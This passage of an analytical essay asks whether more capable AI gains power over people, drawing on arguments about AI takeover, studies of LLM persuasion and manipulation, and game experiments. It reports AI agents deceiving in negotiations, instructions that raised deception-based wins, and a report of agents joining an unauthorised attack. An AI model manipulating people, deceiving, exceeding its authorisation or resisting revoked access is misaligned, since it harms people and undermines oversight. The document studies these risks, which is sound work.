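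Some of Pinker's evidence is now out of date. He wrote in 2022 that no one was using GPT-3, an early language model, to answer email or write legal briefs except as a demonstration. People now use its successors for both. His doubt that one machine could be good at everything is harder to dismiss, because current systems are still much better at some tasks than others.

### Does extra intelligence stop helping?

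The commentator Richard Hanania argued that even if machines can become far more intelligent than people, the extra intelligence might not achieve much. He called himself a complete novice on AI and said his confidence was low. Marginal Revolution quoted his essay in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023).

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania discusses Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that tries to turn everything into paperclips. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.) He argues that intelligence stops helping when a problem is too easy or too hard. Once you understand that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer doesn't help you understand it better. On a very hard problem, such as how to bring democracy to China, someone with an IQ of 160 may have no better idea than someone with an IQ of 120. And no amount of intelligence could persuade Xi Jinping to resign and play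 American football for the Kansas City Chiefs.

The standard model of test performance, σ(a(θ − b)), shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. The table uses a = 1 and invented abilities θ of 0 for an ordinary person, 2 for a genius and 10 for a machine.

| Task | Ordinary person | Genius | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (b = −6) | 99.8% | 99.97% | Almost 100% |
| Moderate (b = 1) | 27% | 73% | 99.99% |
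| Very hard (b = 8) | 0.03% | 0.2% | 88% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, even the genius almost always fails at the very hard task, but the machine usually succeeds. If we looked only at people, we might miss that intelligence makes a practical difference to the task. Likewise, we can't tell from people's failures whether taking over the world is very hard or impossible. The model also assumes that we can extend the scale of ability far beyond humans, which Pinker would reject.

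Hanania considers world domination close to impossible because he thinks societies are too complicated to predict. Doubling the number of people at a party from three to six raises the number of pairs from 3 to 15. A chess program can practise against itself because the practice game is identical to the real one, but an AI that practised taking over a simulated world couldn't be sure the real world would respond the same way. It could proceed one step at a time instead, but each step would be harder than the last and would give people more time to respond. Hanania concludes that a sensible AI might give up on domination and make its company more efficient instead.

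Hanania's readers objected that an AI wouldn't need to understand a society to destroy it. A president can use nuclear weapons to kill millions of people without knowing anything about them. Someone can drive from Los Angeles to New York by watching nearby cars and correcting course, without predicting what every other driver will do. Hanania accepted the point and wrote that his argument from complexity "seems wrong now". He came to prefer Pinker's argument about experiments, which he thought might delay a dangerous AI but wouldn't rule one out.

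The objection is good, but it is about destruction rather than domination. Ruling people requires their obedience, but killing them doesn't. Hanania's original argument may still apply to an AI trying to control a working society.

Another reader suggested that the returns to intelligence differ from one field to another. A mind with an IQ of 1,000 might be unable to solve certain problems in physics but could be extremely good at running a hedge fund. This seems more plausible than a single answer for every field, and it means we would have to study each activity that brings power separately.

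### What does Dario Amodei expect?

The same question came up in 2026, when people on an online forum argued about whether Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes in superintelligence. Amodei has predicted AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The person who started the discussion thought this fell well short of superintelligence. To them, believing in superintelligence meant believing that intelligence beyond the human level would bring large gains in the ability to steer the world.

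Amodei has said that intelligence has diminishing returns. He thinks the ceiling on useful intelligence is extremely high in games such as chess and Go, but that in biology researchers sometimes have to try things and see what happens, and then get new medicines through the regulatory system. He doubts that a godlike machine would be much more effective at such work than 100 million geniuses.

Several people replied that a country of geniuses would already be a superintelligence by the usual definition, and that Amodei differs from others only in expecting it to change the world more slowly. That part of the dispute is about what "superintelligence" means. One participant divided the rest into questions about how intelligent machines can become, how hard the world is to change, and whether a very capable AI would hold back.

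People also disagreed about how many experiments a superintelligence would need. One person pointed out that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard, and asked why a sufficiently intelligent machine would need many experiments once it knew them. Others answered that the laws don't tell you what the world currently contains, so you couldn't work out from physics alone what a dog is. A superintelligence would still need data, but we don't know how much less it would need than human scientists do.

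Amodei's remarks suggest that we choose some of the limits on AI. He said that an AI that didn't have to care about humans might be able to go to Mars and build its own society with automated factories, but that this isn't what his company is trying to do. Drug trials and planning laws would do much less to slow down an AI that ignored them, although it would still have to find materials, build machines and wait for its experiments to finish. So Amodei can expect modest returns from an AI that works within the law without implying that one trying to seize power would face the same limits.

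## Do more capable AI systems also gain more influence over people?

Patel says that training AI on tasks such as coding gives it little power. Researchers can partly test this claim on existing systems. He could be wrong if AI that gets better at such tasks also gets better at persuading people and winning allies.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

Psychologists derive g from the correlations among people's test scores, and researchers have done the same with AI. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzes the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, more than g usually does in people.

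The tests explain part of this difference. An AI test can have thousands of questions because models don't get tired, so chance affects the scores less. All 12 tests also used text, and none covered spatial ability. But even the shorter tests correlated at 0.63, more than human tests usually do.

Later estimates vary. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks (standard tests). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the figure at about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. On four of those benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among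 those released from September 2024 onwards. Newer models may be more specialised, but the last group contained only four models, far too few to tell.

A common factor doesn't have to mean that models have a single underlying ability. Consider four invented models:

| Model | Year of release | Coding score | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
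| D | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

Coding and persuasion skill correlate at 0.92 across all four systems, but within each year, the system that is better at coding is worse at persuasion. The two skills rise together only because developers improved both between 2023 and 2026.

Epoch AI warns of this problem in its data, where the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. Models released years apart rank in much the same order on almost any test. Model size can have a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on much of the same text and try to do well on the same benchmarks.

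Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it improves every skill. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each skill separately, and they work on many because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. After it removed the general factor, a much weaker pattern remained. Anthropic's Claude models were better at carrying out tasks on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would predict. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding.

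In a contingent world, Patel would be right that training on coding does little for other skills. That would be only slightly reassuring, because developers could still train a model to be more influential too. The benchmarks in these studies mostly cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and computer use, so they don't show how influence relates to these skills.

### Are more capable models more persuasive?

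Persuasion is easier to measure than most kinds of influence, and researchers at Google DeepMind list it among the abilities to test for AGI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They instructed each model to persuade the person of a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

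Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could make a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably about the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

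The researchers then tried to train for persuasion directly, by building a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change someone's mind the most and using it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. Models had an average effect of 10.6 points when told to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

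The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong.

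These results partly support Patel. Making a model a hundred times larger would add only about 3.2 points of persuasion, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. But OpenAI presumably didn't update GPT-4o to make it better at changing people's political views. If it didn't, then training for other purposes can increase a model's influence as a side effect, which Patel doubts.

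Larger models may be more persuasive partly because they are more likely to write something readable and on topic. Bocconi University describes research on persuasive messages of about 200 words in which the larger models' advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

Comparisons of more recent models give mixed results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong correlation between models' general capability and their success at changing people's minds on nine controversial topics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies in experiments with 19,145 people. On immigration, talking to an AI raised support for a policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The videos lasted a minute at most, so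 the AIs had more time to persuade people. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no clear difference between an older model and campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have made AI more persuasive.

But their experiments don't separate capability from the other differences between companies' models. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least. The instruction to use facts, which had worked well in 2025, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. GPT-5 was equally capable under both instructions, so capability alone can't predict how persuasive a model will be.

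### Can't persuade or won't?

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In most of the tests, another language model played the person to be persuaded. The models' rankings often differed between tests. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25.

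Much of the disagreement was between tests of honest argument and tests of manipulation. In four of the five tests of honest argument, the models' rankings followed their general capability fairly closely, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.90. In two of the three reliable tests of manipulation, the more capable models did no better or did worse.

In one of those two tests, models were instructed to convince someone of a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models, corrected the claim instead in 64% of its answers. But when it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its overall score was therefore low because it often declined to manipulate, not because it was bad at it. If a developer trained such a model to stop refusing, it might be very good at manipulation.

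### Competing with expert persuaders

Rulers and politicians have to out-persuade skilled rivals, so it matters how AI compares with the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The most successful human persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. The figures below are points on the same kind of 100-point scale.

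| Human persuaders | Their average effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In a separate experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

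AI's lead in influence seems to come largely from speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. Matching some of the world's best debaters is still impressive, but the importance of speed fits Patel's view that AIs' main advantages come from being digital.

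It is less clear why the longer messages worked. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Chen and colleagues found that citing evidence and numbers made no clear difference, while suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, was associated with much larger changes of opinion. Neither group randomly varied the number of claims alone, so other features of the conversations could explain both results.

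Most of the effect also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A ruler needs people to keep obeying, and a single conversation doesn't seem to be enough for that.

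### Bargaining and alliances

In a negotiation, an AI has to influence someone who wants something in return. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain with each other over supply contracts. More capable models obtained more of the total value available to the two sides and were better at avoiding deals worse for them than no deal. This is good evidence that capability helps in business, but gains that both sides share aren't the same as power over an opponent.

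*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. Opening offers strongly affected the final agreement, whatever each side wanted. So an AI that passed Hendrycks and colleagues' tests of understanding people might still have little influence over them.

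An AI model's success in bargaining with other models is weak evidence that it can influence people, who may be harder to bargain with. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research showing that people can exploit AI negotiators by being persistent, and that the AIs tend to give way where a person would hold out. According to *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), models sometimes get low prices with unusual moves that would probably fail against a person.

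Researchers have also tested AI on Diplomacy, one of the games that Patel considers misleading. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) notes that Meta's Cicero reached human-level play by combining a language model with strategic planning. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, partly agree with Patel, saying that planning skill matters more in Diplomacy than skill at dealing with the other players. They designed a simpler game to give social skill more weight.

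Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. They can negotiate in private, share information and send each other troops, but they don't have to keep their promises. Only one player can win. The researchers had 40 students and staff at their university play 82 games, each against three AI opponents. They then ran games from the same starting positions with only AI players.

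The people won 41.5% of their games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of the six models, won 44.6% from the same positions against other models, while AI players drawn at random from all six won 22%. So the leading models were about as good as these people, and weaker models were worse. Alliances were important to winning. In a larger set of games between AIs, the random AI players won 22% of the time when they could negotiate but only 12% when they couldn't.

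Models that are better in general also did better at a game of making and breaking alliances, which counts against a strong version of Patel's claim. But they weren't necessarily better at it because of their training in coding or mathematics. And troops in a board game go wherever the player sends them, whereas real people may refuse to go.

Instructions made a large difference here too. When the researchers told AI players to deceive others where necessary, their win rate rose from 22% to 33%. The instruction made the models more likely to deceive when winning required it, but no more capable.

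### Groups of AI agents

An AI takeover of the kind Karnofsky describes would require huge numbers of AIs to work together. O'Neill and colleagues' game offers some controlled evidence about such cooperation. AI players kept about 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%, a difference small enough to be chance. AI players told to deal with only one opponent kept 77%, so a steady relationship may make agents more reliable. But the AI players' private reasoning showed that they were deceptive in about a fifth of their negotiations.

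Because the game has a single winner, every alliance has to end. The game can't show whether agents with the same goal would stay loyal to each other, or whether more capable agents would cooperate better. Studies of human groups give some reason to doubt that the most capable members always make the best team. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, AI agents play a game of hidden loyalties many times and remember earlier rounds. The paper describes coalitions and deception among such agents as underexplored.

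Agents have also cooperated outside such experiments. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in an unauthorised attack on another company's platform.

### From influence to authority

In the persuasion experiments, people agreed to take part and often talked to the AI for ten minutes or more, but in everyday life they can ignore it or close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach often varies far more than its persuasiveness. Suppose one model shifts opinions by 13 points and talks to a million people, while another shifts them by 5 points and talks to ten million. The second has almost four times the total effect because its developer has more customers, not because the model is more capable.

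Everyday use also differs in that most people aren't talking to an AI that was told to persuade them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) notes that researchers know little about the techniques models use when nobody has asked them to persuade. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even a small, unintended effect could matter.

In the experiments, the researchers decided what the AI should argue for. If a political party did the same, the party would gain power, and the AI would be more like a very good employee. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry about the companies that build the most persuasive models, because those companies can decide what the models argue for. An AI would gain influence of its own only if it pursued aims that nobody had given it.

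An AI can also gain authority without persuading anyone. A company might let an AI run its computers simply because the AI writes good code. This may be the most direct way for coding skill to bring power, and it fits Patel's emphasis on authority and trust. But the company could revoke that access, so the AI would not dominate the company in Pettit's sense unless it found a way to prevent that.

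People may not hand over control to an AI even when it performs well. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a study of more than 200 people who could use AI as an adviser or as a delegate that negotiated for them. They got better results with the delegate but preferred the adviser, which left them in control. Companies may feel more pressure to delegate, because a rival that delegates could work faster and more cheaply.

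None of these studies tests Patel's claim directly. Researchers could do so by taking two copies of the same model, training one further on coding alone, and comparing how well the two persuade and bargain with people. This would remove the differences in size, age and developer that complicate the existing comparisons. To learn about authority, they would have to follow real organisations and see whether more capable systems receive more control over money, staff and computers, and whether people can still take it back.
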